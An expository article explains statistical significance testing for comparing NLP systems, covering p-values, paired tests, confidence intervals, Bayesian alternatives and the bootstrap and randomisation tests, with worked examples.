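# Statistical significance testing in natural language processing evaluation

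## What a significance test says about two systems

Statistical significance testing in natural language processing (NLP) is used to judge whether one language system is better than another or only scored higher on the particular examples chosen for the test. NLP is the field that builds programs, including large language models, to translate, summarise and parse human language and answer questions in it. Its researchers mostly support their claims with scores. They run a new system and an older one on the same test set, a fixed collection of sentences, documents or questions. They then apply a metric, a rule that turns the outputs into a number, and report that the new system's number is higher.

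A test set is a sample. Another thousand equally well-chosen sentences would have given both systems somewhat different scores, and perhaps a different winner. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, treats a benchmark score as a noisy estimate. It warns that a 2-point gap in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. A significance test measures how easily such noise could have produced the gap. Some researchers have urged their colleagues to run these tests since at least 2000, but many papers still omit them.

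### What the metrics measure

Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. F1 suits tasks where a system has to find things, such as the names of people in a news story. It combines precision (the share of the system's finds that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the system finds), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE scores a summary by the words and word sequences it shares with a summary written by a person. BLEU scores translations in a similar way. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, counted the metrics used in the 196 long papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in the field. F-scores appeared in 78 papers, accuracy in 67, BLEU in 26 and ROUGE in 12.

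BLEU needs a closer look, because its construction causes a statistical problem. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the system's output that also occur in a reference translation, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), with BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)),

where c is the length of the output in words and r the length of the reference. The factor BP, the brevity penalty, keeps a system from scoring well by translating only the fragments it is sure of.

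Accuracy is an average of item scores, each 0 or 1, so its error can be estimated with the standard formula for the error of an average. BLEU is calculated from counts pooled over the whole test set, and the result is not the mean of the sentence scores, many of which are zero because the sentence shares no four-word sequence with its reference. In 2004 Koehn, in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave this as the reason the usual formula fails for BLEU, and instead used resampling, which estimates the error by redrawing the test sentences many times. The formula also fails for F1 over a whole test set, because F1 is a ratio of pooled counts.

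The noise from the choice of test sentences can be large. Koehn scored one Spanish–English system on 100 test sets of 300 sentences each. BLEU ranged from 27 to 31 when the sentences in each set came from all over the corpus, and from 21 to 37 when they were consecutive, since consecutive sentences tend to share a topic and style.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Write x for the test set and M(A, x) for the score of system A on it. The gain of a new system A over an old system B is

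δ(x) = M(A, x) − M(B, x).

Subtracting the two systems' scores shows whether δ(x) is above zero. A significance test addresses whether A is better than B on the population from which the test items come. Koehn takes this population to be all possible sentences in a domain, while Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes it to be a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions. Let Δ be the gain that A would show over B on the whole population. The null hypothesis is that A is no better than B there, Δ ≤ 0, and the alternative is that A is better, Δ > 0.

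Dror and colleagues' guide blurs this point by writing the null hypothesis as δ(X) ≤ 0, where X is also its symbol for the dataset in hand. Read literally, the hypothesis is about two scores that are already known, although the surrounding text makes clear that it is meant to be about future, unseen data. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) avoids this ambiguity by giving each system an unknown "inherent" accuracy. The hypothesis is about the inherent accuracies, and the observed scores are evidence about them.

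Occasionally the test set is the whole population of interest. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner needs to answer only those questions. For most test sets, though, people care about the ability the score is meant to measure.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a gain at least as large as the one observed:

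p = Pr(δ(X) ≥ δ(x) | Δ = 0).

X is a random test set of the same size as x. The calculation uses Δ = 0 because, of all the values the null hypothesis allows, that one makes a large gain most likely to occur by chance.

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compare two question-answering systems on ARC-easy, a set of 2,376 science questions. One system answered 1,721 correctly (72.4%) and the other 1,637 (68.9%), a difference of 3.5 points. If both had the same inherent accuracy, the best estimate of that accuracy would be the pooled figure, 70.7%. The difference between two such systems on sets of this size would have a standard error (the typical size of the chance difference) of about 1.3 points. The observed difference is 2.68 standard errors, and the p-value is the area under a normal curve beyond that point, 0.0037.

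A p-value counts as significant if it falls below the significance level, a threshold, usually 0.05, that the researcher should fix before looking at the data. The researcher then rejects the null hypothesis; otherwise, the question remains undecided. A false positive, or type I error, is a rejection when the new system is in fact no better, and the significance level limits how often this happens. A missed difference, or type II error, is a failure to reject when the new system is in fact better. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. For a given test set, a stricter significance level leads to fewer false positives but more missed differences.

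The test just described is one-sided because only a gain for A counts against the null hypothesis. A two-sided test assumes the systems are equal and counts large differences in either direction against that assumption, which doubles the p-value in the ARC-easy case to 0.0074. At the 0.05 level, a one-sided test requires a gain of about 1.64 standard errors, while a two-sided test requires a difference of about 1.96. A one-sided test suits a claim that a new method improves on a baseline, provided the researcher chose the direction in advance. Choosing it after seeing which system won raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%.

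### How large the error is

Koehn illustrates the size of the error with an example in which a human judge marks 30 of 100 translated sentences as correct and the rest as wrong. The best guess at the system's true quality is 30%. The variance of the 100 individual scores is 0.212, so their standard deviation is 0.46. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.046. For a 95% interval and a sample of 100, the multiplier in Koehn's table is 1.9849, which gives a margin of 0.091. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 30% plus or minus about 9 points, or 21% to 39%.

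Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample, halving it would take 400 sentences.

If 95% confidence intervals were computed from many valid samples, 95% of them would contain the true value, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not. Koehn describes such an interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true quality, which is a very common reading but not quite right.

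### Why it helps to compare systems item by item

Suppose a second system translates the same 100 sentences and gets 36 right. Its own interval runs from about 26% to 46%, which overlaps heavily with 21% to 39%, and it would be natural to conclude that the 6-point gain is worthless as evidence. That conclusion ignores the fact that both systems faced the same sentences. If A and B now stand for the two systems' scores on a single item, then

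var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B).

The covariance, cov(A, B), is positive when the two systems tend to succeed on the same items and fail on the same items. The more they do so, the less the gain varies from one test set to another. Two invented cases with identical totals show how much can depend on it:

| | Successes barely related | Successes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 11 | 30 |
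| Only the new system right | 25 | 6 |
| Only the old system right | 19 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 64 |
| Gain | 6 points | 6 points |
| Covariance | 0.002 | 0.192 |
| Standard error of the gain | 6.6 points | 2.4 points |
| One-sided p-value | 0.23 | 0.016 |

The p-values in the table come from the discordant items, those that one system gets right and the other wrong. If the systems were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. Six heads in six tosses has a probability of 1/64, or 0.016. Twenty-five or more heads in 44 tosses has a probability of 0.23. McNemar's test, a standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, uses the same counts.

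Wang likens an unpaired comparison to comparing two students who sat different years' exams, where the one with the higher mark may just have had the easier paper. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing, and by about 8 points with it. This roughly matches the formula's prediction for a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, which halves the variance of the gain. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for the same correlation, which looks like a slip because Miller's own formula gives one half.) Wang found a similar reduction in most of the benchmarks studied, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, so a correlation near 0.5 seems a fair default for current language models.

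Pairing requires only the score of each item for both systems. A reader who has only two published totals cannot compute the covariance and has to use the weaker, unpaired comparison. The ARC-easy calculation above treated the two sets of answers as independent, and a paired test would probably have given an even smaller p-value. BLEU has no item scores to put into the formula, but resampling methods can keep the pairing by drawing the same sentences for both systems in each resample.

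### What people wrongly read into p-values

The calculation of p assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so p cannot measure how likely that hypothesis is. Many people nevertheless read p = 0.01 as a 1% chance that the new system is no better. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, lists this among the errors researchers should drop. If a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 10 really help, at the 0.05 level with a power of 50%, it can expect to find 5 of the real improvements and to get 4 or 5 false positives from the other 90. Nearly half of its significant results would be wrong, although all of them have p < 0.05.

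Sadeqi Azer and colleagues found a related mistake when they surveyed NLP researchers. They described a classifier whose improvement was significant at the 0.01 level and asked what the result implied. The most common answer was that the new classifier would have a 99% probability of coming out ahead if the experiment were repeated, which does not follow. Only 55 of about 450 invited researchers replied, so the survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but the confusion is not limited to NLP. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found similar misreadings throughout, including among professional statisticians.

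A small p-value also does not mean a large gain, because it depends on both the size of the gain and the size of the test set. If two systems with accuracies near 70% differ by half a point and are compared without pairing, the one-sided p-value is about 0.40 on 1,000 items but below 0.01 on 100,000. In the ARC-easy case, where the p-value is 0.0037, a 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.9 to 6.1 points. The data are strong evidence against "no better", but the interval shows, as the p-value alone does not, that the gain could still be too small to matter.

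A non-significant result does not show that two systems are equal. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents must identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them, has 268 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% correctly and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a gap of about five questions, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.243. Opus may be a few points better, Gemini may be slightly better, or the two may be equal, and 268 questions are too few to tell which. They were enough to distinguish Opus from GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6% (p < 0.001). How results are presented seems to affect whether readers mistake non-significance for equality. In research that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% of Australian students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

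The word "significant" is also confusing because in ordinary English it means large or important. Dror and colleagues found that a considerable number of the papers they surveyed used it in that sense, and they asked authors to use it only in the statistical sense. Readers cannot easily tell which sense is meant. When Sadeqi Azer and colleagues asked survey respondents how they would interpret the claim that one system "significantly improves" on another, about 82% expected a hypothesis test behind it and 57% expected a notable improvement. The researchers recommend always writing "statistically significant" or "practically significant" rather than "significant" alone.

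## The case for testing and the objections to it

The argument for significance testing in NLP has four premises:

1. A claim that system A is better than system B is a claim about text that neither system has yet processed.
2. The gain of A over B varies from one sample of text to another.
3. A reader who sees only the gain cannot tell how much it would vary.
4. A test estimates that variation at little cost.

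If these hold, anyone who claims that A is better should report a test along with the gain. The argument implies that a test is necessary for such a claim, but not that it is sufficient, and several objections depend on that difference.

### Who made the case

The organisers of the Message Understanding Conferences, where research teams competed to extract facts from text, were already using significance tests in the early 1990s. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, called testing "a necessary part of empirical natural language processing". Yeh argued that the common tests missed real improvements because they treated two systems' results as independent even when both systems had processed the same text. In experiments on finding grammatical relations such as subjects and objects, Yeh compared two quite different methods on ten sets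 of relations and found a median correlation of 0.38 between their results. Among variants of a single method, 37 of 40 correlations were 0.5 or higher. At a correlation of 0.8, a test that assumes independence requires a gain 2.24 times as large as it should for significance.

Koehn wanted tests that would work for BLEU and for test sets small enough to translate quickly, and hoped that reporting significance would become common practice in machine translation. A year later, in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, Riezler and Maxwell (2005) objected that translation researchers were testing too leniently, reporting differences as small as 0.3 BLEU at confidence levels as low as 70%. At 70% confidence, comparing two equally good systems would produce a "significant" difference about three times in ten.

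Dror and colleagues (2018) argued for testing across the whole field, because researchers who use experiments to confirm hypotheses about language processing need to know that their results are not coincidental. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, found that significance testing had declined in machine translation. They proposed a four-point score that reviewers could use to judge a paper's evaluation, with one point for a significance test.

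### Evidence for the premises

Few people dispute that saying one system is better than another is a claim about unseen text, but it is less obvious how much a measured gain can vary from one test sample to another. Koehn measured this variation by comparing a Spanish–English system with a Danish–English one. On 30,000 sentences, the Spanish system led by 2.0 BLEU. On 100 samples of 300 sentences each, its lead went as high as 4 points, and in one sample the Danish system was slightly ahead. A researcher with only one of those samples could have reported twice the gain measured on the 30,000 sentences, or no gain at all.

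An experiment by Marie and colleagues shows why the size of a gain is a poor guide to its reliability. They took the output of a Japanese–English system from a 2020 translation competition and replaced its last sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because it pools counts across all sentences, and the altered sentence dominated the total. This difference of 6.8 BLEU was not statistically significant, although most researchers would consider it overwhelming. The test resamples the test sentences with replacement, and about 37% of the resampled sets omit the altered sentence, so the two outputs tie on those sets. A gap of 1.1 BLEU between two real competitors on the same test set was significant.

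A pair of scores also does not show how correlated the two systems' results are. In one comparison Yeh reports, two methods had precisions of 64% and 49%. A chi-squared test, which assumes independence, gave a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2, while a randomisation test without that assumption gave one below 0.04.

How much work a test takes depends on what data the researcher already has. Koehn's method reuses sentences that the systems have already translated, so it needs only computing time. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, notes that researchers who compare versions of their own system have all the data they need, but that comparison with other people's systems is much harder. It requires the other system's individual outputs, and if these are unpublished, the researcher has to run that system again. The premise that testing takes little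 work is therefore safe for a team's own variants but weaker for comparisons with published results.

### Test items are not random draws

The usual formulas for inferring something about a population from a sample assume that the sample is random. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, argues that corpora, the large text collections that corpus linguists use to study language, are never random samples. Nobody can sample at random from everything English speakers have said and written, so corpus builders aim for a balance of different kinds of text instead. Koplenig concludes that corpus linguists should give up significance tests.

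The sentences in an NLP test set come from the same sort of material. The Penn Treebank, long a standard resource for testing parsers, contains 2,499 articles selected from 98,732 *Wall Street Journal* stories. Its sentences are business journalism, so a significance test on them cannot support a claim about English in general, no matter how many of them a researcher uses.

The sentences are also not independent, since many share an article, an author or an editor. Yeh illustrates the effect with five tosses of a fair coin, which all come up heads one time in 32. If each toss instead has an 80% chance of matching the one before, the average share of heads is still one half, but extreme results become more common, and all five tosses come up heads about one time in five. Similarly, a system that happens to suit a particular article may win on twenty sentences at once, and a test that treats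 them as twenty independent results will give too small a p-value. Yeh left the problem for future work in 2000, and Dror and colleagues still listed it as open in 2018.

One reply is to use a test that assumes less. Riezler and Maxwell point out that approximate randomisation, which randomly swaps the two systems' outputs to see what gains chance would produce, does not require a representative sample. But they also say that without one, the test permits no formal inference about the population. A researcher can then conclude that the gain on these 2,000 sentences was more than a chance effect, but extending that conclusion to unseen text requires a separate argument that the text is similar.

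A better reply, I think it fair to say on behalf of the testers, is that the objection hits untested claims just as hard.

Using a gain as evidence that one system is better, without a significance test, also assumes that the test set resembles other text, and it gives no estimate of the noise. Dependence between test items also usually biases the significance test in a known direction. When neighbouring items tend to favour the same system, the test underestimates the real variation, so a gain that fails it would also fail a more accurate test. A significant result is then weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, but a non-significant one is still a useful warning. Even Koplenig (2019), a critic of such testing, says in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* that some test of whether a difference is due to chance would often be beneficial, and outlines one.

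### No two systems are exactly equal

Another objection is that the null hypothesis is false before anyone collects data. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that people never choose words at random, so a hypothesis of randomness is never true of language, and with enough text a test will almost always reject it. Koplenig responds that a test requires only that the researcher sample at random, even if speakers don't choose words that way, but agrees that arbitrarily small effects become significant as samples grow.

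Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, make the same point about NLP systems, arguing that any difference between two systems, however small, will be significant on a large enough test set. Their evidence is that two systems almost never get identical scores on a test set. This is not enough to support the claim, because two equally good systems would also get different scores on most samples. The conclusion is still probably right, because two different programs are unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy over all possible text.

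The objection is much weaker when the null hypothesis is that A is *no better* than B. Assuming the two systems are never exactly tied, the one-sided p-value approaches 0 as the test set grows if A is better, and 1 if B is better. A very large test set therefore shows which system is better, which was the claim at issue.

Trivial gains also need far more data to reach significance than most NLP researchers have. For two systems near 70% accuracy whose item scores have a correlation of 0.5, an observed gain of 0.1 points reaches p < 0.05 only with about 570,000 items. Trivial differences may well reach significance when corpus linguists count words in very large collections, but they seldom do on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

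The objection about systematic error is harder to answer. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2018) stress in *Abandon Statistical Significance* that the usual null hypothesis assumes zero systematic error as well as zero effect. Suppose systems A and B are equally good on the text people care about, but the test set contains slightly too much of a genre that suits A. Adding more items from the same source will not remove this bias, and with enough items the difference it produces becomes statistically significant.

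### Abandoning the threshold

McShane and colleagues mainly oppose the habit of sorting results into "significant" and "not significant". In the biomedical and social sciences, they argue, a result must have p < 0.05 before editors give much thought to the study's design, earlier evidence or the plausibility of the mechanism. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the right balance between false positives and missed differences depends on how serious each kind of error is, which varies from problem to problem. Dror and colleagues cite McShane's group among those who would abandon testing because its independence assumption is so hard to meet, but that describes Koplenig's position better.

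Requiring statistical significance for publication also distorts the published results, because significant results from noisy studies exaggerate the effect. If a new system is really 0.5 points better and the standard error of the gain is 1 point, only observed gains above about 1.6 points are significant at the one-sided 0.05 level. Every significant result then overstates the improvement more than threefold.

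McShane and colleagues would keep p-values but report them as continuous values and weigh them with the other evidence. They would accept a paper with p = 0.2 if the question were interesting and the interpretation accurate. They do not think a different statistic would help if people used it in the same way. A confidence interval has the same fault if readers only check whether it contains zero, as does a Bayes factor with a conventional cut-off.

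In NLP, by contrast, p < 0.05 cannot have been a general condition of publication, because most of the experimental conference papers in the survey by Dror and colleagues reported no test. Bestgen describes a different condition, "state-of-the-art" status, which means a higher score than the best previous system. This is also a threshold, set at a gain of zero, and it takes no account of noise. The objection to judging a result by one number applies to it at least as strongly. If NLP researchers gave up tests but kept their leaderboards, they would still have a yes-or-no verdict but would know less about whether to believe it.

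Marie and colleagues acknowledge the debate, citing Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar's 2019 editorial *Moving to a World Beyond "p < 0.05"*. They answer that testing is still one of the most cost-effective ways to check how far a difference between two scores can be trusted. This is a good reason to calculate p-values, and the critics accept calculating them, but it does not justify the 0.05 threshold. The case for testing requires only an estimate of the noise, and a researcher can report p = 0.03 or p = 0.08 without labelling either result significant or non-significant.

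### Gains too small to matter

A gain can be real and still make no difference to users. Riezler and Maxwell accept this but think small gains are still worth detecting because they help developers understand which changes improve a system. A gain of 0.3 BLEU might therefore matter to someone building a translation system but not to someone reading its output, and the p-value does not reflect this difference.

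To separate size from certainty, Zhu and colleagues built a toolkit that reports an *effect size* next to the p-value. The best-known measure it offers is Cohen's d:

d = (mean gain per item) / (standard deviation of the gains).

The statistic in a paired t-test, a standard test for average differences, equals d × √n, where d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items. Unlike the p-value, d does not depend on the size of the test set. In an example from the toolkit, two systems' item scores average 0.2846 and 0.2805. The mean gain is 0.0041 and the standard deviation of the gains is 0.112, so d is about 0.037, a tiny effect. With about 2,000 items, that gain would reach p < 0.05 in a one-sided test. With 20,000 items, the p-value would be minute, but d would still be 0.037.

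Researchers often calculate metrics such as BLEU over groups of sentences, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the size of the group affects Cohen's d. They used groups of 15 sentences in an experiment on 16 Chinese–English systems. If the sentences were independent and the group score were a simple average, grouping by 15 would divide the standard deviation by √15 and make d nearly four times as large, with no change in either system. Values of d from different papers are therefore comparable only if the groups are the same size. For accuracy, the gain in percentage points is usually easier to interpret than d, though someone still has to decide how many points matter.

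### Confidence intervals for the gain

Bestgen proposes that researchers report a confidence interval for the difference between two systems instead of a significance test or a ranking. To compute it, researchers resample the test items with replacement thousands of times, recalculate the difference each time and take the interval from the distribution of results. The method works for any metric, including BLEU and F1. A larger test set narrows the interval but does not make a trivial gain look important, because readers can see from an interval of 0.1 to 0.2 points, for example, that the gain is small.

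Bestgen tried this on five systems that judge whether a laptop review is positive, negative or neutral about a particular feature. BERT-SPC beat MemNet by almost 5 points of accuracy, a significant difference, but the 95% interval ran from 1.3 to about 8 points, so the improvement could be substantial or nearly negligible. Bestgen suggests further comparisons on independent data, especially as MemNet is the smaller model. The same data illustrate a problem with significance thresholds. MemNet was significantly better than TD-LSTM and ATAE-LSTM was not, even though the lower ends of the two intervals were almost identical.

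Bestgen also studied a system that estimates the intensity of emotions in tweets, removing one component at a time and repeating the evaluation with 20 different random divisions of the data. For joy, removing a convolutional network lowered the correlation with human ratings by between 0.006 and 0.018. The loss was significant in 7 of the 20 runs, so a researcher who had done only one run might have reported either result. The confidence intervals were more consistent. Their lower end never exceeded 0.007, so none of the runs gave good evidence that the network made an important contribution.

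Dependent items affect confidence intervals as well as p-values. If sentences from the same article tend to favour the same system, a method that resamples sentences one by one will make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that the p-value is too small. As Bestgen acknowledges, a 95% interval also serves as a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. A reader who checks only whether it contains zero is therefore still applying that threshold. But the interval also gives a range of plausible gains, which readers can compare with the gain that would be worth having.

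### One comparison described in several ways

Neither a p-value nor a confidence interval gives the probability that A is better than B, which is what many readers want to know. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues argue that researchers should first decide exactly what they want to claim and then choose a method that can support it. For claims about the probability of a hypothesis, they recommend Bayesian methods. These start from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what is believable about the systems' accuracies before the experiment. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a *posterior*:

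P(accuracies | data) = P(data | accuracies) × P(accuracies) / P(data).

Their example is the ARC-easy comparison, with its gain of 3.5 points. They use a uniform prior, under which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each system. The same data then yield these descriptions:

| Description | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value | 0.0037 | If the systems were equally accurate, a gain this large would occur in 0.37% of test sets |
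| 95% confidence interval | 0.9 to 6.1 points | The method that produced this range captures the true gain in 95% of samples |
| 95% posterior interval | 0.9 to 6.1 points | Given the prior, the true gain has a 95% probability of lying in this range |
| Posterior probability of any gain | 0.996 | Given the prior, the new system is almost certainly better |
| Posterior probability of a gain above 1 point | about 0.97 | Given the prior, the gain very probably exceeds 1 point |

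Sadeqi Azer and colleagues report a narrower confidence interval, 1.4 to 5.7 points, because they mistakenly multiply the standard error by 1.645, which gives a 90% interval. The correct interval includes a gain of 1 point, which theirs excludes.

They also conclude that the data cannot support a 95% probability of a gain above 1 point, because the posterior interval starts at 0.94 and so overlaps with the *region of practical equivalence*, the range of differences too small to care about, which they set at 1 point either way. But the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so their rule requires a 97.5% probability of a gain above 1 point, not 95%. Under their own model that probability is about 97%. The region can also be used to show that two systems are equivalent for practical purposes, if the whole posterior interval falls inside it. A non-significant p-value never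 shows this.

The two intervals in the table agree because the prior is flat and the test set is large. For the same reasons, the posterior probability that the new system is no better (0.004) almost equals the p-value. Someone who misread the p-value as the probability of the null hypothesis would be nearly right here, but only by implicitly assuming the flat prior.

That prior is hard to believe for two competing systems. It implies a 98% probability that their accuracies differ by more than 1 point, and it makes a gap of 40 points a serious possibility. With a more sceptical prior, such as one centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that the new system is better falls only from 0.996 to 0.99, but the probability of a gain above 1 point falls from 0.97 to 0.91.

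The prior matters even more for the *Bayes factor*, which measures how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compare the hypothesis that the two accuracies are within 1 point of each other with the hypothesis that they are further apart. Under the uniform prior, the second hypothesis has a probability of 98% before the data are considered and about 97% afterwards. The Bayes factor is about 1.4 in favour of near-equality, although under the posterior the systems still very probably differ by more than a point. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues warn that Bayes factors are highly sensitive to the prior and advise researchers to justify their choice of prior or report results under several.

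## How the bootstrap and randomisation tests work, and whether the choice matters

Standard paired tests need a score for every item, and several NLP metrics do not provide one. Yeh ran into this problem in 2000, after showing that tests which treat two systems' results as independent understate the significance of a gain. Researchers can compare two systems' recall relation by relation, because each system either finds or misses each grammatical relation in the test set. Precision is harder to compare because its denominator is the number of relations a system proposed, and two systems propose different relations. F1 has the same problem because it is calculated from precision, and BLEU has no item scores either.

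Approximate randomisation and the paired bootstrap both avoid this problem by recalculating the whole metric thousands of times on altered versions of the results. The two tests alter the results differently, and for some years translation researchers believed that one of them gave significant results too easily.

### Approximate randomisation

If two systems were interchangeable, either of them could have produced any given output. The test therefore swaps their outputs at random and looks at how large a gain the swapping alone can produce. In the form that Riezler and Maxwell set out for translation, it runs as follows:

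1. Calculate the observed gain, δ(x).
2. For each test item, toss a fair coin. On heads, swap the two systems' outputs for that item.
3. Calculate the gain between the two mixed sets of outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, and let c be the number of repetitions in which the gain is at least δ(x). For a two-sided test, ignore the signs of the gains.
5. Calculate p = (c + 1)/(R + 1).

The added 1 counts the real, unswapped results, which are one of the possible arrangements. It also prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

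Yeh used a version of this test on two methods for finding modifier relations, on a test set with 103 relations to find. The one-sided results were:

| Metric | Method I | Method II | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.6% | 24.3% | 0.00009 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 64.1% | 0.025 |
| F1 | 47.5% | 35.2% | 0.014 |

Only one of the two methods proposed each of 86 relations, some correct and some spurious. There are 2⁸⁶ ways to divide these between the methods, too many to try, so Yeh drew 1,048,576 of them at random. In 14,794 of these, Method I led on F1 by at least the observed 12.3 points, which gives p = 14,795/1,048,577, or 0.014. The sign test applies directly to recall, so it can be used to check the shuffling. Method I alone found 28 relations and Method II alone found 6. The chance of at least 28 heads in 34 tosses is 0.0001, which agrees well with the shuffling result for recall.

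Yeh reassigned relations one at a time, whereas Riezler and Maxwell swapped whole sentences. The difference matters if a system tends to get relations in the same sentence right or wrong together. Swapping whole sentences keeps those relations together, while reassigning them separately treats them as independent and makes the p-value too small.

Neither test requires the researcher to rerun a system or rescore its output from scratch. For BLEU, the researcher can store the lengths of the output and the reference for each sentence, along with the number of matching word sequences, and then just add up these counts in each repetition. For some metrics, researchers can now avoid random shuffles altogether. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, give an algorithm that calculates the exact p-value. On a common dataset, it ran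 ten times faster than 20,000 random shuffles.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates the drawing of new test sets. Ideally a researcher would collect another 300 sentences, translate them with both systems, note the gain, and repeat this a thousand times. Koehn's method draws the 300 sentences from the original 300 instead, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. It assumes that samples drawn this way vary about as much as fresh samples would. The steps are:

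1. Calculate the observed gain, δ(x), on the n items of the test set.
2. Draw n items from the test set at random with replacement, keeping both systems' outputs for each item drawn.
3. Calculate the gain on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of resamples in which the new system fails to beat the old one.

Koehn used 1,000 resamples and declared a system better, at the 95% level, if it scored higher on at least 95% of them. Larger numbers are now practical, and O'Connor (2018) recommends 10,000 to 100,000 in the lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*. With 1,000 resamples, a p-value that should be 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007 from random resampling alone, so two runs of the same test can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With 100,000, the standard error is 0.0007.

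### Both tests on five sentences

Suppose two taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, process five sentences of ten words each:

| Sentence | Old tagger, words correct | New tagger, words correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Total | 35 | 42 | +7 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. With so few sentences, it is possible to work through every case instead of sampling.

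The randomisation test has 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, since each sentence is either swapped or not. Swapping a sentence reverses the sign of its gain. Only three arrangements give a total of 7 or more: the original one, the one that swaps sentence 5 (total 9) and the one that swaps sentences 4 and 5 (total 7). So the one-sided p-value is 3/32, or 0.094. A researcher who drew 999 random arrangements would expect c to be about 94 and p about 0.095.

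The bootstrap has 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples. One of them consists of sentences 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 and has a total gain of 8. The old tagger scores higher in 31 resamples and the two tie in 40, so the new tagger does not score higher in 71 of the 3,125, which gives p = 0.023.

At the 0.05 level, then, the gain is significant by the bootstrap and not by randomisation. The cause is the spread of the simulated gains. If d is the gain on one sentence, the variance of the average gain is

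- mean(d²)/n under random swapping, here 3.8/5 = 0.76;
- (mean(d²) − mean(d)²)/n under the bootstrap, here 1.84/5 = 0.37.

The bootstrap measures the spread of sentence gains around the observed gain, while randomisation measures their spread around zero, so the observed gain widens the randomisation distribution. This makes little difference on a test set of normal size. A gain at the edge of significance is about 1.64 standard errors, so its square is about 2.7/n times the variance of the sentence gains, where n is the number of sentences. With 2,000 sentences, the variances of the bootstrap and randomisation distributions differ by around 0.1%.

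### Two ways to read a bootstrap

One way to get a p-value from a bootstrap is to count the resamples in which the new system fails to beat the old one. Another, from a 2012 paper by Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, is to count the resamples in which the gain is at least twice the observed gain. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, presents the second method.

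The factor of two follows from the definition of a p-value, which assumes the null hypothesis that the new system is no better. Under that hypothesis, gains would centre on zero. The resampled gains instead centre on δ(x), because they come from a test set on which the new system happened to lead by that amount. The researcher therefore subtracts δ(x) from each resampled gain and counts how many results still reach δ(x), which means counting the resamples whose original gain was at least 2δ(x). Without the subtraction, about half of all resamples would reach δ(x), and no gain would ever be significant. In the textbook's example, 47 of 10,000 resamples reach twice the observed gain, so p = 0.0047.

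According to reading-group notes from ÚFAL, the computational linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, the two counts agree when the resampled gains average δ(x) and are distributed symmetrically around it, because a resampled gain is then as likely to fall below zero as above 2δ(x). The first condition holds for any metric that is an average over items. The second holds for large test sets by the central limit theorem, since averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution.

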